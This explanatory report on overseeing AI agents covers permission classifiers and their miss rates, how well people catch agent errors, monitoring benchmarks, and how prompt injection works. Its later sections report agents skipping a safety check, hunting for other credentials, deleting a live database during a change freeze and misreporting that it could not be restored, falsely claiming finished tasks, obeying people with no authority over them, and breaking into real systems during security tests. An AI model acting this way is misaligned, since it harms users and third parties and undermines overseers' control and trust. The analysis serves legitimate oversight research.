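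The announcement also compares real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends Manual mode for sensitive work. Riskier jobs may therefore have been more common in manual sessions, which could explain some of the gap.

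### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI and Cursor have each built a reviewer called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe Cursor's.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review | Cursor's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Everything in the third tier | Requests to go outside the sandbox | Actions that no allowlist or sandbox covers |
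| What the reviewer can see | User messages and tool calls | A condensed record of the session, including shortened tool outputs | The action in context, and files in the project |
| Share blocked | 0.4% of ordinary actions | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| Published miss rate | 17% of 52 real overeager actions | 9.7% of synthetic overeager cases | None |

In an illustrative count of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. An automatic reviewer checked the other 720, which would each have prompted the user under manual approval. It approved 713 and denied seven, which is about 1% of the actions it reviewed and 0.07% of all actions. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

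The miss rates aren't comparable either. OpenAI used artificial cases because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions, and these may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security. It does not check what an agent does inside the sandbox, and it is not designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

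Cursor uses a small model because the agent has to wait for each verdict. The model can open files before deciding, since a command such as `python script.py` doesn't show what the script does. Gomes and McPeak ran the same case several times. If the verdict kept changing, they took this as a sign that the policy was unclear and revised it. About 7% of chats in this mode include at least one interruption. This shows that the reviewer is convenient, but we would need a miss rate to judge whether it is safe.

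Cursor has made its reviewing agent the default for new users. In Codex, the user reviews actions by default, and OpenAI offers a reviewing agent as an option.

### When the request doesn't state the limits

Independent tests have produced much higher miss rates on vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 operations tasks in which the goal was clear but the permitted targets or level of risk were not. Auto mode let through 81% of the out-of-scope actions, partly because over a third of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which belong to the second tier and aren't reviewed by the classifier. The classifier still missed 70% of the out-of-scope actions it did review. These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous.

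In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The rates at which they blocked permitted and forbidden actions did not differ significantly.

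Most of these errors came from missing information. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one request was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. The researchers then added one sentence stating the limits and asked the checkers again about the same 132 or so actions and the permitted ones.

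| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's 67% differs from the earlier 54% because the checker doesn't always give the same verdict and there were only 24 such actions. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, but a real user's instructions may be incomplete or wrong.

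Stating the limits helped the agents as well as the checkers. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. In the currency job, a sentence such as "change the code, but do not modify any stored invoices" would therefore help the agent choose its actions and the classifier judge them.

A stronger checking model was not a reliable substitute. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer at the second stage, which the harness treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

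Seeing tool outputs did help once the limits were clear. Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave ten model configurations the same checking procedure, and adding the outputs cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. Anthropic hides tool outputs from its classifier to protect it from planted instructions, so the classifier doesn't see this information.

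Sometimes a command is exactly what the user requested but has an effect the user didn't expect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a deployment tool that also overwrote the project's source code. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. The proposed alternative is to run the command in a sandbox first and give the approver a short report of what changed. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record. A person could use such a report too, since "this will change 340 old invoices" is much easier to judge than the command itself.

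### Should rules require approval of every action?

The 2023 OpenAI paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* listed requiring approval, automatic monitoring and the ability to interrupt an agent among its safety practices. People disagree about whether law or regulation should require approval at every step. Anthropic argues in its February study that it should not, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position because it sells agents that work for long periods.

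The tester experiment supports it in one respect. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, people blocked only six that auto mode had allowed, so requiring both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. In OpenAI's example, a user would spend two hours answering 720 prompts at ten seconds each.

However, the testers in the experiment did not own the code and had no unstated wishes about it, so they had little chance to use what people usually know better than a classifier. Yang, Zhou and colleagues found that checkers fail mainly when such wishes are missing from the request. The owner of the invoicing program would know that old invoices must not change, and could refuse a command that a classifier without that information would allow.

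Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk increases with autonomy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* notes this view and argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an inevitable result of greater capability, so a developer could give a very capable agent little freedom. Neither position requires a person to approve every file edit.

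A narrower rule could require approval only for irreversible actions. About 0.8% of tool calls on Anthropic's API appeared irreversible, so this rule would produce about 80 prompts per 10,000 actions. Fewer prompts would reduce fatigue, but the testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The rule would probably also need to specify what the prompt shows, such as the action's effects. It would also require a reliable way to identify irreversible actions, and a classifier can make mistakes.

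The EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. Its article on human oversight, which does not yet apply, covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It would not normally cover an ordinary coding assistant. Providers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

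The Act requires advance confirmation only when a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify the match before the organisation using the system acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. Elsewhere, the article calls for measures that help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A company that only added an approval request to every action might not meet that standard if its staff approved nearly all the requests without reading them.

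## How often do people notice that an agent has made a mistake?

A user who approves a harmful command without reading it may still catch the mistake later, in the agent's log or in the finished work. In the invoicing program, the user would have to notice that a customer's billing date has moved from the 31st to the 28th, even though all 42 tests pass. Few experiments have measured how often people notice such mistakes, and most were small. In two experiments from 2026, people who judged finished work missed 46% of the errors in one and 61% in the other, although both groups had good reason to look for them.

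### Silent defects in short programs

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the last two, the code passed the checks but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

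Reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones, so a reviewer's confidence is a weak indicator of whether the code is correct.

Most participants did make an effort to check. The table shows how far they got.

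| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after testing a relevant requirement | 26 |
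| Fixed the defect in some other way | 2 |

In one task, the agent's code calculated a member's balance from a list of charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in this task but only 8% in the hardest one, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

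Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs. Participants also spent more of their time not typing when they recognised the defect, which may mean they were reading or thinking, so a company that judged reviewers by their keystrokes could underrate careful ones.

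Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their tests were better targeted, though they did not check more often. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

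### Reading an agent's log

To check an answer that an agent found on the web, a user has to look at what the agent did or repeat the search, whereas a programmer can at least run an agent's code. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research system in which agents browse the web, run code and handle files while the user follows along. The system logs the agents' steps in text and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check the system's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

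In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again, so the results reflect the work of the person and the agent together. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart when it contained only two.

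Participants found the logs long and repetitive, so the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand for the second study. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to the evidence. The third, a specification, listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and the assumptions it had made. Participants used each summary to judge two wrong answers and one right one.

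| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the gap. Participants' explanations also suggest why the flowchart did worst. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website in a sensible order without showing that it misread the price there.

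For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full log and linked each requirement and assumption to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary log, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that the whole difference came from judgments of right answers. With each display, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers.

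Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds compared with 271 with the ordinary log. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The researchers suspect this was because the display put a green tick beside each completed requirement, even when the agent's log wrongly recorded it as met. The study was too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy, but it gives developers a reason to measure errors caught as well as users' satisfaction.

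### Does reviewing a plan catch errors?

Users of *Magentic-UI* also see a plan before work starts. They can edit it, ask for another version or accept it, and the system asks for approval again if it has to change the plan later. It always asks before actions that its developers marked as irreversible, such as uploading a file. For actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a model decides whether to ask.

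Participants in the first log study had these controls, and 16 of their 31 results were still wrong. Some important choices came up only while the agent was working. For example, the aquarium's website had a box to tick for residents of Washington state. The agent assumed that the user was not a resident, and only two participants noticed. A user would have had to know about the box already to catch this mistake from the plan.

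*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a much larger study of plan review, with 248 people recruited online. An agent built on GPT-3.5 planned six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight, and carried them out in a simulation. About half the participants could edit the plans. Separately, about half could approve or correct each action as the agent worked. Three of the six original plans were flawed.

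Participants who could not edit the plans trusted flawed and correct ones equally often. Averaged over the tasks, 87% expected the plan to give the correct outcome, whether or not it was flawed.

Editing didn't make people's trust more accurate. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, but average plan quality fell slightly, mainly because people made good plans worse. Editing did improve one flawed plan, which put the two currency exchanges the user had asked for into a single step, so the agent carried out only one. None of the participants who couldn't edit got the correct result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could. The flaw was in the plan's format, which the tutorial had covered, but most participants still missed it.

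The participants were crowdworkers judging an old model's plans for errands that were not their own. People may check plans for their own projects more carefully, as Claude Code users' frequent rejections suggest, but a rejection rate doesn't show how many flawed plans they accept. Reviewing a plan gives users a good opportunity to add preferences, as many did in the aquarium study, but there is little evidence that it helps them catch errors, and people in the study by He and colleagues trusted most plans, good or bad.

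A plan can also affect how people review the finished work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers put a lot of effort into planning, which included drafting plans with the agent, writing key pieces of code themselves and splitting jobs into small parts that were easier to check. But in later reviews, some treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, and assumed that passing tests guaranteed correct code. A reviewer who relied on either assumption would miss the shifted billing date.

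### Taking part during the work

The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked. Some waited for signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, and a few found it easier to stop the agent and start again than to correct it halfway.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that works in stages and is meant to make it easier for users to take part. It pauses when it changes data or a formula, or when it makes a decision that affects later steps. The user sees the formula and the reason for it, and can ask a question or correct that step alone. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them and keeps the original version for comparison.

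Sixteen people did one financial task with PISTA and another with a plain version of the agent, which made all its changes and then summarised them. They completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% without it. They detected an average of 1.75 problems per session with the plain version and 2.12 with PISTA, including some that PISTA itself pointed out. With PISTA, participants also explained more fully what the agent had done, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result.

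Sabouri and colleagues conclude that participants caught errors that a later review would have missed. They base this on participants' comments. For example, one participant believed that the final answer would have been zero without going back. If taking part had prevented many errors, the completed spreadsheets should have been noticeably better. Another comment was that trusting PISTA more reduced the need to check thoroughly, which could reduce the benefit.

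He and colleagues found a clearer benefit in one task, planning a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When participants could correct individual actions, the success rate rose from about 5% to about 23%, though most attempts still failed. These participants could compare the itinerary with the request when the agent chose it, which they couldn't do when reviewing the plan. Taking part in both planning and execution also increased participants' mental workload.

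For the currency job, this suggests that the agent should pause at a few decisions with large consequences, such as how to store exchange rates, instead of at all 200 actions. It would still have to recognise those decisions.

### Supervising several agents

People who use slow agents want to do something else while they wait. In the first log study, eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running and review its work later. When they returned, the long logs made it hard to work out what had happened. One of the two people who noticed the assumption about Washington residents happened to be watching at the right moment.

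All the participants in that study ran three tasks at once, so it can't show how many errors they would have caught with only one. But supervising more agents encourages shorter checks, because the review time limits how many agents one person can handle. If an agent works for *T* minutes at a time and each result takes *r* minutes to review, one person can keep up with 1 + *T*/*r* agents. With 30 minutes of work, that is four agents if each review takes 10 minutes and seven if it takes 5. In the programming study, however, people spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they found the silent defect as on the others.

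Two of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they had to review the code again after each fix, and one explained that the agent might have changed something else. How much developers read depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line because their colleagues relied on knowing how the code worked, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Seventeen interviews can't show how much agent-written code people merge without reading it, and the share probably differs widely between projects.

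### Using another model to find hidden choices

If a user can't read the whole log, another model could select the few decisions worth checking. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test how well such monitors work. It has three parts with 100 cases each:

- SpecGAP removes about five requirements from a program's documentation. The monitor must find the important behaviour that the documentation no longer specifies.
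- SilentSwap changes five behaviours in a program so that they contradict the documentation, while all the existing tests still pass. The monitor must find the changes.
- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what came before the objection, and must identify the decision the user would want to check.

In one example of the last kind, the agent's clean-up would delete saved data that the user wanted to keep. Across eight models, monitors that read the original record cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. The range rose to 37% to 61% when the researchers organised the record into what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded, with links to the original text. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did best.

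Monitors also did worse on longer sessions, where users need the most help. For three of the models, the average rate without the added structure fell from 67% for the shortest third of the sessions to 42% for the longest third. These rates may be somewhat too high, because a monitor that cites more evidence is more likely to include the right piece. The sessions also include only decisions that a user noticed and objected to, and decisions that nobody noticed could be harder for a model to find too.

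SilentSwap partly addresses that problem because the researchers know what they changed. Without the added structure, the models scored 0.13 to 0.69 out of 1 at describing the changes. The best score with it was 0.73, so even a good monitor misses many silent changes.

Sun and colleagues also added their monitor to Codex for five research tasks. In one, the agent's checks of a connection to an outside service passed, but the checks had only reused saved responses. With the monitor, Codex told the user that the live connection remained untested. Without it, Codex did not disclose the main problem in any of the five tasks. The researchers chose these cases as demonstrations, so they don't show how often the monitor would help. The user also has to understand the warning. In the programming study, participants produced evidence of a silent defect five times without recognising what it meant.

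### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people with the job of supervising it, while depriving them of the practice they need to step in when something goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents. It has five main premises:

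1. Agents can take costly or irreversible actions that nobody predicted. Testing them in advance and reading their final output will not catch every problem, so people need to oversee them while they work.
2. To do this well, a person needs sustained attention, knowledge of the task and an accurate understanding of what the agent is doing.
3. Agents produce material faster than people can review it, and repeated approvals encourage quick, habitual decisions.
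4. People who delegate a task get less practice at it. Experts lose some of their skill, and beginners may never acquire it.
5. Developers may train or evaluate agents using people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that overseeing agents gradually reduces people's ability to oversee them, and that current products make this worse. They want developers to treat the needs of human reviewers as seriously as agents' abilities.

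Good evidence supports the third premise. Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, and people in the log studies felt overwhelmed by the amount of text. The fourth premise has less direct support. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of other kinds of AI use, including one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. One person in Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews described "getting rusty" at coding. But none of the experiments described here followed the same people for months, and frequent users of agents were no worse at finding silent defects. The fifth premise describes a possible feedback loop that nobody has yet demonstrated in a deployed product.

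Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers stay alert by sometimes recording their own judgment before seeing the agent's, taking breaks, and regularly doing the work without AI. An organisation could also plant known errors to measure what share its reviewers miss, which it can't learn from counting approvals. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance. They also want the people who approve work to have nothing to gain from its approval.

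One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The programming study gives the objection some support, because participants went from fixing 28% of silent defects to fixing 51%. But they had just seen which of their solutions had failed. A user whose invoices go out on the wrong date may not find out for months, and so has little chance to learn.

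Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools can help, but argue that explanations can also increase misplaced trust, and that no display can fix an exhausting work schedule. The third log study supports the point about trust, since the improved display made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Monitors such as those Sun and colleagues tested might do better by reducing how much people have to read.

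The hardest objection to answer is that agents may improve faster than their reviewers decline. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has shown that better training will make oversight unnecessary, and that flexible systems serving people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. But agents don't have to be perfect for users to be better off. Suppose an agent gets 20 jobs in 100 wrong and its user catches 60% of the errors, which leaves 8 undetected. If a later model gets 5 wrong and a less attentive user catches 20% of those, 4 go undetected, half as many as before. This is an improvement only if the remaining errors are not much more harmful, and a user who has lost the habit of checking would have trouble telling whether they are.

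## How do agents come to take harmful actions nobody asked for?

A wrong billing date is a fault in work the user requested. An agent can also do damage outside the request, for example by deleting old invoices while it tidies the database. In its post on building auto mode, Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeager behaviour: the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve.
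- An honest mistake: the agent misunderstands what its action will affect.
- Prompt injection: planted text redirects the agent to an attacker's purpose.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own.

In a chat, any of these causes leads only to a bad reply, but an agent running in a loop can do damage before anyone reads its output. The remedy depends on the cause. Stating the limits more clearly should restrain an overeager agent, but an attacker's text can tell the agent to ignore them.

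### Going further than the user meant

One user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A Git branch can exist on the user's own machine, on a server the whole team shares, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones. A chatbot would have replied with the same command, but nothing would have happened until the user ran it.

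Loops also encourage overeager actions because the turn continues after a command fails, so the model treats a refusal as one more problem to solve. In another case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching the computer's settings for other credentials that might work. In a third, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing new software, so the agent reran the command with an option that skips the check.

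A human engineer might do either of these things, sometimes with good reason, but the credentials may belong to a different job, and the check may protect systems that other people use. The agent's written reasoning may not reveal the problem, because it looks like ordinary troubleshooting. The log also includes attempts to restructure a live database and a case where an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster. These cases come from Anthropic's staff, who know the tool well, and the company selected them as illustrations, so they can't show how often other users have the same trouble.

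### Misjudging what an action affects

An agent can take the kind of action the user requested but choose the wrong target. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent looked through the jobs running on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have been a colleague's. A chatbot with no access to the cluster would have had to leave the job number blank for the user to fill in.

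Anthropic gives two typical mistakes of this kind: treating a shared resource as a test copy, and treating someone else's branch as the agent's own. Both happen because the agent knows little about its surroundings. An employee may know from months of conversation that a database called "staging" contains real customer data, while the agent knows only the name and what its commands return.

The best-known case outside an AI laboratory happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, although a rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have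 been possible.

The agent wrote afterwards that it had panicked, but this is weak evidence about the cause, since a model could plausibly write that whenever someone demands an explanation. The agent may have misjudged what the command would do, been overeager to make a repair, or both. Nothing prevented the deletion because the freeze was an instruction in a conversation, and the agent still had the access it needed to violate it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which should help regardless of why the agent acted as it did.

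### Why reading web pages and email is risky

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one sequence of text. Even when each item is labeled with a role, the model has to infer which sentences are instructions to it, and it can get this wrong.

An agent can't ignore every instruction it reads. If the user asks it to install a program, it should follow the steps in the program's manual, but if the user asks it to summarise a supplier's invoice, it should report the words "pay within 30 days" without paying. An attacker writes text designed to make the model follow instructions that it should only treat as information.

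With a plain chatbot, the user usually chooses the text and pastes it in, and the worst outcome is a misleading reply. An agent finds text itself, most of which the user never sees, and has tools to act on it. Suppose the currency job sends the agent to a website for exchange rates, and someone has planted a sentence there telling AI assistants to send the project's passwords to an outside address. An agent that obeys can read the passwords and send them within one turn. An agent that reads email is even more exposed, because a stranger can put text in front of it just by sending a message.

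Success rates for such attacks mean little without the number of attempts. According to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

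If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, eight attempts would have reached about 79% (1 − 0.822<sup>8</sup>). Reaching that level took up to 200, so the attempts were far from independent. Some situations must have been easy to attack, while about a fifth resisted every attempt. A user therefore can't infer much about a particular setup from an average success rate. An attack that is unlikely to succeed against any one user can still succeed many times overall. If it works once in a thousand tries and 10,000 agents read the same poisoned page, the attacker can expect ten successes.

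Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reported that, among its tests of agents' safety, Claude Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection, with gains in coding, computer use and browsing. In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect attacks, which arrive through material the agent reads. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, without the additional safeguards used in Anthropic's products. These results make the February percentages a poor guide to current models. However, they are only comparisons with earlier models, and a persistent attacker can still succeed against the most robust model so far.

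Comparing companies is harder because they measure different things. VentureBeat notes that Meta's published figures are for a separate set of guardrails, which cut the rate of successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark of 97 tasks. These results shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's rates, which are for a model working in a browser.

In auto mode, Anthropic scans files, web pages and other tool results before they reach the agent, and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take control of it. The auto mode classifier then judges the agent's actions without seeing the planted text, so an attack has to get past both checks. A developer can also limit the damage in advance by restricting what the agent can read. For example, an agent that looks up exchange rates doesn't need the project's passwords, and it can't leak them if it has no access to them.

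### Taking orders from the wrong person

An agent that several people can message faces a similar problem even if nobody hides anything, because it has to work out whose requests count. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, file storage, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord for the study *Agents of Chaos*. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

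A researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but later revealed that a secret existed, and the researcher asked it to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. As the researcher kept pressing, it looked for alternatives and eventually offered to reset its entire email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. It asked for confirmation twice and got it both times. It then went ahead and lost access to its mail, without properly verifying that the secret was gone.

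Asking before a drastic step is usually right, and Ash asked twice. But it asked the person who wanted the reset, and the email account belonged to someone else's assistant. A confirmation protects an owner only if the owner gives it, and a display name in a chat doesn't prove who is typing.

Shapira and colleagues describe eleven such cases. Agents disclosed private information, obeyed people with no authority over them, and adopted unsafe practices from other agents. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of its machine showed it hadn't. In a less dramatic failure, an agent told to check email and respond when appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had specified when a conversation was over. It took several days of rewording the instruction to fix this, ending with a rule to reply only to unread mail.

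The study shows that these failures can happen, but its design makes it impossible to estimate how often. The researchers were trying to cause failures, and Shapira and colleagues treated one clear counterexample as enough to prove a weakness. They also gave the agents unrestricted command-line access and let people other than the owners message them directly, against OpenClaw's security recommendations. However, the setup was safer than many real ones in that each agent had a separate virtual machine, whereas OpenClaw on a personal computer can by default reach all the files and accounts there.

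The agents also showed little initiative, and people started most of what happened, including most of the harm. The agents could schedule their own work but rarely did. They usually went back to their owners for detailed instructions, even after an owner had told one of them to act independently.

### Four break-ins during security tests

A model with a goal of its own would be the hardest case to guard against, since neither clearer instructions nor better information would change that goal. In a loop, it could act directly through many small steps, none of them alarming alone, rather than having to persuade a user as it would in a chat. When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, it said it was not seeing models pursue their own goals in practice at the time. The agents that sabotaged one another in its later experiments were still trying to do what their users had asked.

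The closest documented cases come from cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems. In each test, the model was told to find a hidden piece of data belonging to a fictional company. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The safeguards that come with released models were off, as is normal in such tests, and the instructions did not specify which systems were part of the test. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

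| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then used credentials that leaked from one of the systems that installed it | Described most of them as part of a simulation and ignored most of the rest |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
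| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems after its assigned target shut down | Decided the internet was a replica, then stopped on recognising a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet analysed this in depth |

Fifteen outside systems installed the malicious package, but it did much less harm than it could have. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that deliberately test new packages in isolation, and the library removed the package within an hour.

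When Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it regarded them as honest mistakes, closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. By September, having learned more, the company had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

It tested those statements by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each command's output from the run, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described only three of them, or 1%, that way. Some of this gap is reasonable, because the instructions for the run had said there was no internet, so the model had a reason to expect a simulation and the fresh copies did not.

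In a second, more convincing test, Anthropic restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added evidence that the software library was real. The model said the target might be real in about 88% of these reruns, up from about 11%, but it still went on acting outside its test environment in about 45%, roughly the same share as before. It abandoned that route every time only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the site was live on the public internet. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

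Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps working on the task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the exercise, so these incidents are not examples of a model with its own agenda. They also don't fit the idea of an honest mistake, since better evidence did not correct the error.

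### Momentum

The loop seems to contribute to this behaviour. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then let Mythos 5 continue from points near its harmful actions. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, it stopped 90% of the time. That fell to 55% when one round of the model's own activity followed the reminder, and to 40% with three rounds.

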